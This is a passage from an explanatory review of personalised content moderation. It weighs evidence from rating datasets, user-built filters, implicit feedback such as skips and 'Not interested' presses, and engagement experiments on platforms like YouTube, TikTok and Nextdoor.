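error = level for the dataset and algorithm + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × sparsity + adjustment for the number of test ratings

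Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations. The 95% interval for the disagreement coefficient is 0.016 to 0.033, clearly above zero. On a scale from 0 to 4, the squared range is 16, so a coefficient of 0.025 corresponds to an increase of 0.4 in mean squared error. If the typical RMSE is 1.0 for someone with average disagreement, it would be about 1.18 for someone one standard deviation higher. This increase is larger than the whole gain from knowing a person's exact sensitivity in the earlier worked example.

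Part of this is unavoidable, because shrinkage makes the largest errors for people far from the average. But people can have high disagreement scores for different reasons. Someone who clicks at random will disagree with others a lot, and no method can predict their ratings. Someone whose texts happened to be controversial will also disagree with others a lot. The score also ignores how far apart the ratings are. On the Twitter reply that five people rated 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the person who chose 2 disagrees with all four others, as does Ben, who chose 0, while Ana, who chose 3, disagrees with only three.

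The result therefore doesn't show how badly the algorithms treat people with consistent but unusual views. Identifying those people would take repeated ratings.

It also applies only loosely to offence. Only 22 of the 46 sets concern abuse, hate or offensiveness, and ten of those are the questions in Measuring Hate Speech, all answered by the same people. Other sets are about emotions, humour or politeness. The disagreement effect persisted when Lowmanstone and colleagues repeatedly resampled the families of datasets, so it does not depend on any single family. However, they give no separate figure for offensive content.

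Moscato and colleagues' results suggest that people far from the majority are harder to predict, but that a profile improves predictions more for them than for others. They singled out 155 very tolerant raters in the Kumar data, about 4% of those in the experiment. On more than half of all the comments they rated, these people gave a 0 when the most common verdict was "toxic". A model trained on majority labels predicted their labels with a macro F1 of 0.544, and a personalised model raised this to 0.673. For everyone else, the score rose only from 0.693 to 0.746.

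### Why people who rate more are not predicted better

In the regression, sparsity had almost no effect on accuracy (coefficient 0.001, not significantly different from zero, p = 0.158). Predictions were about as accurate for people who had rated few texts as for people who had rated many. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that users who care about privacy could withhold ratings with little loss of accuracy, although they note that a correlational study cannot confirm this.

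This is compatible with the learning curves, because a learning curve compares predictions for the same person after few and after many ratings, while the regression compares different people. Suppose Gina has typical reactions and Hugo has unusual ones.

| | Ratings given | Error after 5 ratings | Error after all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 20 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hugo | 200 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Each extra rating reduced the error for both users, but the error is still larger for the user who gave ten times as many ratings. The regression adjusts for disagreement, but people who rate a lot may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how fast they work or how carefully they read.

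An effect would also be hard to detect in these data. To save computing time, the researchers kept at most 10,000 texts and 500 people per dataset. That left the average person in Measuring Hate Speech with only about four ratings, while the 18 people in a collection of posts from the social network Gab had about 1,700 each. Within each dataset, most people are at a similar point on the learning curve, and the Gab raters are well past the point where it flattens.

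The regression's weighting pushes the estimate in the same direction, because it gives more weight to people with more test ratings, who mostly have more training ratings too. The estimate therefore depends mainly on differences among frequent raters, for whom another 50 ratings change little. Some of the 15 algorithms, such as the one that predicts each text's average rating, don't use the person's own ratings, so a longer history cannot directly improve their predictions.

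None of this supports advising a new user to withhold ratings. Every person in the study had at least one rating in the training data, and the experiment never removed anyone's ratings to test the effect. The 2021 test by Kanclerz and colleagues did vary the number of labels for the same people, and predictions improved from the first label on. The regression is better evidence for the narrower point that collecting more ratings from everyone will not by itself make predictions as accurate for dissenters as for other people.

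### When the profile is accurate but the law forbids the result

A more accurate profile creates a different problem for users like Ben, because a filter that predicts his reactions well may show him hate speech that is illegal in many countries.

Moscato and colleagues tested the personalised model on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to evaluate hate speech detectors. It contains 2,563 clear cases of hate, including direct threats, and 1,165 similar sentences that are not hateful. The model predicted how each rater would label every sentence, and the team counted how many of the hateful ones it detected.

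| Model | Share of clear-cut hate caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 94.1% |
| Personalised, for the 155 very tolerant raters | 41.8% |
| Personalised, for all other raters | 86.6% |

For the tolerant raters, the filter would have let through more than half of the hateful sentences. Most of the majority model's misses involved altered spellings or implicit insults, but the personalised model also missed some open threats. Even for ordinary raters, the personalised model caught fewer hateful sentences than the majority model, so the risk extends beyond a small group.

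The remedy was a second classifier that does not depend on the user. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt based on the European Union's Digital Services Act and the definition of illegal hate speech it refers to. That definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, religion or national origin, among other things. The model outputs a judgment of whether a text breaks the rule and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The system hides a text that the personal filter would show if this boundary classifier flags it with enough confidence, but the classifier cannot cause the system to show a text that the personal filter would hide.

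On HateCheck, the boundary raised the tolerant raters' macro F1 by more than 30 points from 0.535. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the boundary classifier on its own catches 99.6% of the hateful sentences. The boundary could also make predictions less accurate for users on ordinary comments, so the next table compares predictions for the Kumar comments before and after adding it, using each rater's own labels as the standard.

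| Confidence required | Raters with any changed prediction | F1 improved | F1 worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 85 | 33.0% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

About as many people gained as lost, and the average macro F1 changed by less than 1%. Some people gained because the personal filter had wrongly let through comments they found toxic. At a required confidence of 85, the boundary changed predictions for 42% of the tolerant raters, for whom the personal filter was most permissive, and 31% of the others.

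The losses could be larger in practice. The boundary classifier's scores on HateCheck imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-hateful sentences when the team accepted its classifications at every confidence level. Those sentences are deliberately difficult, and some quote abuse to condemn it. People who follow discussions of racism would see many posts that do this. Moscato and colleagues also expect larger losses on platforms whose users' preferences are further from the law.

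HateCheck is only a stand-in for illegal content, since nobody has labelled its sentences as legal or illegal under European law. Some also express hate against women, while the definition the researchers quote does not mention sex. The 41.8% figure therefore shows that a personal filter can miss extreme content, but not how often the filter would break the law.

It is also unclear how many of the 155 raters are really so tolerant. For 62% of them, the personalised model predicted "not toxic" for every comment in the test, and some of these people may have simply clicked through the survey. A filter based on such answers would remove protection from people who never asked for that. A fixed boundary limits the damage from this mistake for the worst content, but for milder content the service would still have to ask users whether they want to see it.

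## Evidence from people building their own filters

In nearly all the experiments so far, the people who gave ratings never saw the resulting filter. Some research teams have let people build a filter, look at what it hides and judge the result. These studies are small, and many participants were students, but they can show things that ratings alone can't, such as whether people can say what they want hidden.

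### Labels, rules or prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of building a filter. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates with no programming experience, imagined that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", removing 35 on average, and these labels became that person's test set. Participants then spent 15 minutes on each method, in random order.

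With the first method, they labelled more comments. A simple classifier learned from these labels and selected the comments whose predicted labels were least certain for them to label next. With the second, they wrote rules, such as removing any comment that contains both an insult and a political term from their lists. With the third, they prompted GPT-4 with descriptions of unwanted comments in ordinary language. The table shows prompting's lead over the other two methods in percentage points.

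| Minutes | Labels: precision | Labels: recall | Labels: F1 | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 15.9 | −1.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 14.1 | −2.3 | 23.2 | 10.5 |

The leads in recall and F1 are all statistically significant, but in precision only the lead over labelling at five minutes is. On average, prompting came within 5% of its best F1 after five minutes and then levelled off, while recall with rules kept climbing. Precision with rules and prompts did not improve, because participants mostly added descriptions of new kinds of unwanted content instead of narrowing the ones they had.

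Final accuracy differed by no more than half a point across the three methods. Prompting's recall was 23 points higher than that of rules, so it removed about eight more of the 35 unwanted comments. If accuracy was equal, prompting must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether it is better therefore depends on which mistake a person minds more. One participant thought seeing unwanted content was far worse than losing a few posts. Another wanted to keep seeing even "really crazy people" to avoid living in an echo chamber.

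Participants showed no significant preference among the methods when ranking them for real use. People who had only a vague sense of what they disliked found labelling easiest, because they could react without explaining themselves. Those who could name a broad category, such as hate speech, found prompting easiest. Rules suited a single painful subject. One participant would use them after a bombing that affected them personally, since a short list of words would cover the subject.

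Each method also failed in its own way. One participant who wanted to remove calls for violence couldn't find enough of them to label or think of words to put in a rule against violence. GPT-4 often applied prompts too broadly and once removed the comment "Jessica is the best". It also sometimes kept a comment that a participant had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove.

One participant could not get GPT-4 to treat calling someone a fool differently from a serious attack. The two differ in severity, and a threshold for hiding content is a level of severity. People can easily name a kind of content in a prompt, but they have few words for how much of it they will tolerate. Newer models may follow such distinctions better, but users still have to put them into words. By contrast, a few ratings can roughly show a person's general tolerance but reveal little about their tolerance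 for any one subject.

Participants looked at about 133 comments on average while labelling, and the resulting filters still performed worse than those built from prompts. But the classifier started from almost nothing and had no access to other people's ratings, so it had to learn what an insult looks like as well as what the participant found offensive. GPT-4 could already recognise insults. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels are a poor basis for a filter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method only with its usual kind of software.

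### Starting from twenty labels

IndieLabel, a tool for checking the Perspective classifier against one's own opinions, gives the labelling method the help it lacked in that comparison. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the border between toxic and non-toxic.

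*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) predicts the user's other ratings from these 20 answers and the individual ratings in the classifier's training data. It uses collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorization. Training takes about 30 seconds. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* (Lam, Pan and colleagues) describes a public version that predicts ratings for thousands of posts. The user picks a topic, sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings, and reads those comments before reporting anything.

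Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention, such as veiled hate that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged. They also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it.

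Stanford HAI reports that the team found 20 labels sufficient. But an audit can tolerate larger errors than a filter because it combines ratings across many comments. If each predicted rating is typically off by a full point and the errors are independent, the average over 100 comments on one topic is typically off by only about 0.1. A filter has to decide about each comment separately, so averaging doesn't reduce its errors.

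If the 20 labels don't reflect a user's view of a particular topic, averaging the predictions for that topic won't correct the error. If the user is half a point more tolerant of reclaimed slurs than the model predicts, the average for that topic is half a point too high, however many comments it covers. The tool could then wrongly report that Perspective's scores match the user's. Users can catch this by reading the comments, but only on topics they think to check. They can also rate more examples to improve the model.

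*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) also starts from 20 labels but uses them to write a prompt. A language model drafts a description of what to catch and what to leave alone, then revises it to fit the labels. In a study with 16 people, half built a filter for political hate speech and half for comments about food culture. Each person labelled another 100 comments to test the filter.

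The paper reports that F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.76 after three user-guided revisions. That can't be right, because F1 is never higher than the average of precision and recall, which was 0.61 before the revisions and 0.66 after. The accuracy and F1 columns are probably swapped. In that case, accuracy rose from 71% to 76% and F1 from 0.57 to 0.64.

Three rounds of automatic revision, with no further help from the user, did about as well as revision guided by the user. Yet all 16 participants preferred guiding the revisions, and on average they rated the guided revisions more effective. They may have fixed the mistakes that mattered most to them, which a count of errors does not show, or they may have valued the result because they had worked on it. Either way, a user's satisfaction with a filter is weak evidence of its accuracy.

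The test labels were not entirely stable. While revising the filter, one participant decided that it should never have caught some of the comments and changed their labels.

### Asking instead of inferring

Some sensitivities would rarely show up in a few ratings. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people who find ordinary content distressing. One could not bear pregnancy announcements after a miscarriage, another had a phobia of jewellery, and a third was recovering from an eating disorder and wanted to avoid pictures of food. Other people's ratings don't help, because hardly anyone else objects to such posts, but the person can explain the problem in a sentence.

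DIY-MOD, a browser extension made by researchers, lets people build their own filters. The user describes a sensitivity or uploads a picture, then answers questions from a language model, such as whether all jewellery is a problem or only some. The user also sets how strong the sensitivity is and whether the filter lasts a day, a week or indefinitely. DIY-MOD then changes the upsetting part of a post, for example by blurring it, painting over it or rewording a sentence, so the rest remains readable.

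Fifteen people used DIY-MOD on Reddit for about an hour each. They said they felt more in control, but some came across nothing that matched their filters, so the sessions are weak evidence of how well it detects what upsets people. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts. They preferred the system's first choice to another of its highly ranked options 63% of the time for images and 79% for text (guessing would give 50%). This tests whether the system can predict how a person would want a post altered, given that the post is a problem.

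A manual check found that all the sampled text edits and about 89% of the image edits had worked. About 7% of the altered images did not match the user's description. These figures don't measure how many upsetting posts got through unaltered.

The usual objection to this approach is that people can't list in advance everything that offends them, and the interviews support it. A woman with a phobia of centipedes reacted to a picture of brain coral in her son's ocean book because the pattern resembled centipedes. She probably wouldn't have thought to list coral. She also said that what she could cope with online depended on the day. One of the YouTube creators who used Wang and colleagues' system thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but when he had to label examples, he realised that he didn't "have very clearly formed preferences".

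This is a good argument against relying on a single description at sign-up, but a weaker one for inferring the profile from ratings. A system that learns from ratings would also have missed the coral until she saw it and reacted. Lowering the threshold for everything would probably have missed it too, while hiding many other posts. Descriptions and rating-based systems both need a way to learn from such failures, but a description may be easier to correct because the user can state the exception directly.

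### Correcting a description

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, studied how people correct such descriptions. In their preliminary interviews, 10 of 15 people found it hard to say unprompted what they wanted filtered, and all 15 thought it would help to see what the platform seemed to have inferred about them. Their tool, DiscomfortFilter, therefore infers a user's interests from what they click and ignore, then discusses a written summary of those interests with them. The user then approves rules in ordinary language, and a language model hides whatever matches them.

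One user learned in this way that the platform had classed her as interested in relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. She wrote a rule to hide posts on the subject. Later, the tool's log of hidden posts showed that the rule had removed part of a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction. The log helps with the problem of one-sided feedback because users can find wrongly hidden posts without seeing everything the filter has caught.

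Over a week, the 24 participants each changed existing rules about 12 times and added about 10 or 11 new ones. Most of the changes came from conversations about the log. People evidently could not write the right rules on the first try, but many were willing to fix them.

At the end of the week, each participant judged 10 items the tool had hidden and 10 it had shown. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 84.4%. The precision is a fair estimate, but the recall is far too high for a real feed, because half the judged items had been hidden, while the tool hid only 124 of the 1,093 items in an average participant's feed. The last two rows of the table apply the sample's proportions to that feed.

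| Items | User wanted them hidden | User wanted them shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, hidden by the tool | 173 | 67 |
| Sample, shown by the tool | 32 | 208 |
| Average week, hidden by the tool | 89 | 35 |
| Average week, shown by the tool | 129 | 840 |

On these figures, the tool caught 89 of 218 unwanted items, a recall of about 41%, and wrongly hid only 4% of what participants wanted to see. The estimate assumes that participants picked the items at random, as instructed. They may also have been quicker to call an item unwanted when asked to judge it than while browsing. "Discomforting" is broader than "offensive", since it includes embarrassing adverts and horror stories late at night. Even so, written rules seem to have missed most of the unwanted content, despite a week of corrections.

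### What people make of sliders and word lists

On most platforms that offer personal moderation, the user moves a slider, flips a switch or lists forbidden words, which requires much less input than a description. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let 24 people try four such controls on an imitation Twitter feed and interviewed them about the results.

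Two of the controls were toxicity sliders that looked alike but worked differently. The feed had 30 comments, 20 of them toxic, with five at each of four levels. The first step on the "intensity" slider removed the five worst comments. The first step on the "proportion" slider removed five of the 20 at random, so someone who mistook it for the intensity slider would still see, on average, almost four of the five worst.

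Based on their interviews, Jhaver and colleagues called for clearer definitions of what such controls do and greater use of example comments. Scale habits affect even a well-explained slider, because two people with the same hiding threshold may understand "mildly" and "very" toxic differently. Examples of what each level removes would let them choose by their reaction to the comments instead of by the label.

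The imitation feed made the choice easier than it would be in practice. Its comments came from the Kumar data, and the researchers kept only those whose five ratings were within one point of each other. This rule excluded the reply about "a weirdo making memes", which Ana and Ben rated so differently. Ten of the 24 participants were students, and the researchers favoured applicants who wrote clearly about toxic content, so less interested users might find the settings harder to understand.

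Many participants were bothered by offensive posts but did not want strict filters, because they were afraid of missing something relevant or felt that they should hear other people out. A system that infers thresholds from offensiveness ratings alone would hide more than these people want. Users who set the threshold directly can take such reasons into account without having to explain them.

The participants also recognized that choosing settings takes mental effort, and thought that platforms and lawmakers should share the responsibility. This work can be tedious and unpleasant. In the comparison of three methods, people looked at an average of 127 comments while writing rules and 53 while writing prompts, and many were the kind they wanted to avoid. Five well-chosen ratings are a small burden by comparison, which is a practical reason to infer at least the general level.

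### Whether a filter still fits later

In the two laboratory tests that measured accuracy, participants labelled the test comments and built the filter in the same session. Their mood and their idea of the task were therefore much the same for both, which probably makes the filters seem more accurate than they would a month later.

A few studies lasted longer, but none fills this gap. DiscomfortFilter's users kept changing their rules during the week and judged the result only once, at the end. Ten YouTube creators used Wang and colleagues' system for three weeks and built 41 filters. Their opinions of it did not change noticeably from week to week, but nobody tested the filters on held-out comments. The 12 people who returned for the second DIY-MOD study saw posts that matched their earlier filters, but they chose between two altered versions and did not judge whether the original still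 upset them.

No study seems to have left a personal filter unchanged and tested it on the same person's new judgments weeks later. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by having participants build a filter and label 100 test comments, as in the existing experiments, then label the same comments again a month later. Because the filter never learned from those labels, random inconsistency would lower its score equally both times. If it matched 76% of the first labels and 70% of the second across enough people, their preferences would have shifted, though perhaps only with their mood.

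## Evidence from implicit feedback

Most people never build a filter or rate comments for one, but platforms have records of what users hid, reported, skipped, replied to and lingered on. Any of these reactions can signal offence, though all have other causes too.

### What one reaction is worth

A reaction is informative if people react that way much more often to posts that offend them than to other posts. Suppose 2% of the posts in Ana's feed offend her. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

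| Reaction | What else produces it | Chance if the post offends her | Chance if it doesn't | Share of such reactions due to offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports it | disagreement, a feud, suspected spam | 5% | 0.02% | 84% |
| Presses "Not interested" | boredom, adverts, poor quality | 20% | 1% | 29% |
| Replies | agreement, argument, habit | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| Lingers | curiosity, enjoyment, slow reading | 40% | 20% | 4% |
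| Skips quickly | boredom, hurry, not having taken it in | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| Neither hides nor reports | tolerance, habit, not knowing the buttons | 75% | 99% | 2% |

If 200 of 10,000 posts offend a user, and she presses "Not interested" on 40 of them and on 98 of the other 9,800, then only 40 of her 138 presses are on posts that offend her. A quick skip or no reaction leaves the chance that a post offended her close to the original 2%.

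Interviews in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) support the difference between the first two rows. Twenty-one participants said they used "Not interested", for reasons including lack of interest, adverts and poor quality. Only three mentioned reporting. Participants reserved blocking and reporting for strong reactions, such as to offensive posts.

Filling in the table with real numbers would require data on what people did with a post and how offensive the same people found it, and such data seem to be missing. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), many studies of recommender systems treat a low rating as a sign that an item was unwanted or harmful, and a music-streaming dataset treats skips the same way. The paper describes KuaiRand as the only known dataset that records these kinds of negative feedback separately.

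Platforms still have to decide how much each reaction counts. Social Media Today lists the penalties in X's current ranking system, which lowers a post's score if it predicts that the user will react badly. A report has a weight of −234, a mute −59, "Not interested" −43 and a block −31. If the system multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of the reaction, a 1% chance of a report lowers a post's score as much as a 5.4% chance of "Not interested". The small penalty for blocks is surprising, given that the interviewees reserved blocking for strong reactions.

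### Hiding toxic posts and measuring engagement

If people tended to turn away from offensive posts, time spent and clicks would be a rough guide to what offends them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. It hid anything that a classifier estimated about three in ten raters would call toxic, which was 7% of what these users would have seen.

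People used the platforms less when the toxic posts were gone. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Users opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Likes, posts and other public reactions barely changed on Twitter and fell by 10% on Facebook, though that drop could be due to chance. People may not want to be seen endorsing a toxic post even if they want to read the argument below it.

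A second experiment tested whether people click on toxic posts because they like them. Among 4,120 survey participants, those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. When asked how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts, participants seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one and the profane post more entertaining. A click alone therefore doesn't show whether someone enjoys a post or dislikes it but is curious.

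The drop in engagement was larger among people who had seen more toxic content before the experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat that earlier exposure as a sign of tolerance and suggest that tolerant people lose more interest when toxic posts disappear. But the extension also hid more posts from these people, which could explain the larger drop even if everyone were equally tolerant.

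Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found no such drop in two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and that its own model rated as likely to break the rules. This cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid those that scored 0.70 or higher, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter measurably changed how often people visited, how much they read or what they wrote.

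The researchers conclude that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation. But the 95% figure is misleading because there was so little to hide. In the unfiltered group, offensive items made up about 0.13% of the posts and comments people viewed, so the filter removed roughly one item in a thousand, compared with 70 in the browser experiment. Even people who cared a lot about offensive posts might not change their habits over so small a difference. A service can't conclude from stable engagement that its filter suits people, or that they don't mind what it misses.

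Reports in the Nextdoor data also reveal little about any one person. Before the second trial, participants reported roughly one in 30,000 of the posts they viewed. In the filtered group, reports did not measurably fall when nearly all the offensive posts disappeared, so many reports may concern something other than toxicity, though numbers this small are weak evidence. In the first trial, people did much of their reading of reported comments before anyone had reported them. Those early readers left the same record whether they tolerated the comment, were offended but unwilling to report it, or had not taken it in.

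### Engagement compared with what the same people want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with people's own judgments. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers collected the top ten tweets the system chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

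On average, people wanted the system's choices only slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). A profile that counted engagement as approval would therefore tend to record a preference for these political tweets that the users did not have.

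This study provides the closest available link between such signals and the same users' explicit judgments, but the link is indirect. It compares two sets of tweets chosen for each person and doesn't show whether that person lingered on a particular tweet they disliked. The participants were crowd workers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They were also asked whether they wanted to see a tweet, which depends on more than whether it offended them.

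People's answers about which tweets they want to see partly reflect whether they agree with the tweets. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets each person most wanted. It contained less anger than Twitter's own ranking and less hostility towards the reader's political side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. It also had fewer tweets from political opponents. If Ana hides a tweet or says she doesn't want to see it, she may be offended by its tone or simply disagree with it.

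More recent work again suggests that people can enjoy a platform without toxic posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment. Participants answered weekly surveys about their overall experience. Asking about individual posts as well would have helped show which reactions indicate offence.

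### What happens after someone presses a button

Clicking a button to hide content is a more direct signal, and several teams have tested how platforms respond to it. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation gave YouTube users a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group that determined what the button sent to YouTube, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the videos people had rejected.

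| What the button sent | Later recommendations judged too similar | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The middle column comes from Tubefilter (2022) and the last from Gizmodo. The 39% is a share of the video pairs that the assistants labelled, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants. Mozilla had picked many of those pairs because they looked similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate at about 2.3% over all pairs in the group whose button sent nothing. The comparison between buttons still holds.

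A YouTube spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo replied that the study ignored how YouTube's systems work. The spokesperson also said that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. A person who rejects one gruesome war video may still want news about the war, so a similar recommendation is not always a mistake. Mozilla concedes that a single rejection need not rule out a whole topic.

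*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a much better result for one of the same buttons, using simulated users. Automated accounts watched 40 videos on a topic such as antitheism, then tried to remove the topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on those shown beside a video. These accounts pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's participants who used their assigned button rejected only about five videos each. Those participants may also have kept watching similar videos, which YouTube would have treated as a sign of interest.

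Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it against unwanted recommendations. More than half of all respondents had therefore never used it for that purpose, and the absence of presses is weak evidence that a user tolerates what YouTube recommends.

How often people press a button may also depend on where it is. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the extra button gave feedback on about 80 of every 1,000 videos they watched, compared with 37 for people without it. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers removed anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. If the difference is real, redesigning a menu could make users seem about twice as easily offended even though their views haven't changed.

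TikTok relies heavily on viewing time, so skipping matters more there. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts to receive cooking videos, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts so that each copy could react differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped everything, and only 4.75% for copies that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". In ten of 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, marking videos reduced the topic significantly more than skipping them.

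The accounts were scripts, so none of them was bored or offended. TikTok's system still showed them less of the topic they skipped, as it would for a person with either reaction. That may be good enough for a feed, because the user sees less of something unwanted. But if a service also counted those skips as evidence of sensitivity, it would start hiding posts on other subjects from people who are just tired of recipes.

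The effect often did not last. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that went back to watching a topic they had been skipping received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened less often when accounts had used "Not interested". Someone who has avoided upsetting videos for weeks could therefore get many more of them after watching a few out of curiosity.

According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Not interested" on a single post stops recommendations from its author and makes the system try to show less similar content. Separate controls cover sensitive content and particular words. Those controls are better evidence of what a person wants hidden, because someone who merely finds a post boring is unlikely to change them.

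### Exposure in ratings of chatbot answers

Explicit ratings can also mislead if a profile mixes a person's reactions with what they happened to see. A bachelor's thesis by Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, provides a clear example. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, to build a profile of each person's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. The weight of each answer is

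dislike = 1 − rating / 100

and the profile value for one kind of toxicity is

sum of (dislike × toxicity) / sum of dislike

A high value is meant to indicate a sensitive person. But the formula is a weighted average of the toxicity of the answers a person saw, so the result always lies between the lowest and highest toxicity among those answers.

| | Toxicity of the answers | Ratings | Profile value | Profile value minus average toxicity seen |
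|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 and 0.3 | 80 and 20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Ben | 0.4 and 0.6 | 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ben's profile value is almost twice Ana's, even though Ana strongly prefers the milder answer and Ben doesn't care. Subtracting the average toxicity each person saw, as in the last column, would remove most of this error.

Slanina acknowledges that the values mostly reflect exposure, but looks for a real effect of sensitivity as well. When people compared answers to the same prompt, they disliked the more toxic ones more, and this tendency was somewhat stronger in people with high profile values (correlation 0.18). They also tended to choose less toxic answers, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.31 for the six kinds of toxicity. Squaring these last correlations suggests that the profile accounts for 2% to 10% of the variation in such choices. These percentages may be too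 high, because the profiles and the checks seem to use the same ratings.

The browser experiment treated people who had seen a lot of toxic content as tolerant, while this formula makes them look sensitive. Exposure alone supports neither conclusion, and it depends partly on the person's own behaviour, since someone who asks a chatbot provocative questions will probably get more toxic answers.

### The profile-shuffle test

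The thesis then uses the profiles to choose between chatbot answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote eight answers, and the system picked the one whose toxicity best suited the profile of the prompt's writer. The error is the average difference in toxicity between the chosen answer and the one the writer had preferred in PRISM. Four selection methods each had an error 23% to 28% lower than no selection.

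That improvement could come from choosing answers that suit almost everyone. A profile-shuffle test checks this by randomly giving each person someone else's profile, choosing again from the same eight answers and recalculating the error. Repeating this thousands of times shows what error to expect when people are given someone else's profile. If the real profiles do no better than most of the shuffled ones, the improvement does not come from tailoring answers to each person.

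For the simplest method, the error was 0.01432 with the right profiles and 0.01440 on average with shuffled ones. About 42% of the shuffles did at least as well as the right profiles, as did 59% for a second method tested this way in the thesis. Giving everyone the population's average profile lowered the simplest method's error to 0.01353. The personal part of the profile therefore did not detectably reduce the error.

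Two other measures did change with shuffling. The first was whether the system most reduced the kinds of toxicity to which the person is sensitive, according to the profile. The typical correlation was between 0.43 and 0.51 with the right profile and between 0.19 and 0.23 with a random one. This confirms that the system follows the profile it receives, but it would do so even if the profile were wrong about the person.

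The second measure covers only the kinds of toxicity for which a person's profile value is above the median. It counts how often the chosen answer is more toxic than the one that person preferred. With the simplest method, this happened 41.2% of the time with the correct profiles and 44.5% with shuffled ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Slanina concludes that the average error had hidden a real personal effect.

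However, the same profile determines both where the system tries hardest to reduce toxicity and which kinds of toxicity the measure counts. Even if every user's profile were random numbers, the system would still choose milder answers on the kinds that count for that user, and shuffling the profiles would still make the result worse. A fairer test would use held-out ratings to decide which kinds of toxicity count for each user.

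The thesis also required about 20 rated answers per person. A service with only five would be even less likely to separate sensitivity from exposure.

### Using reactions together with a few ratings

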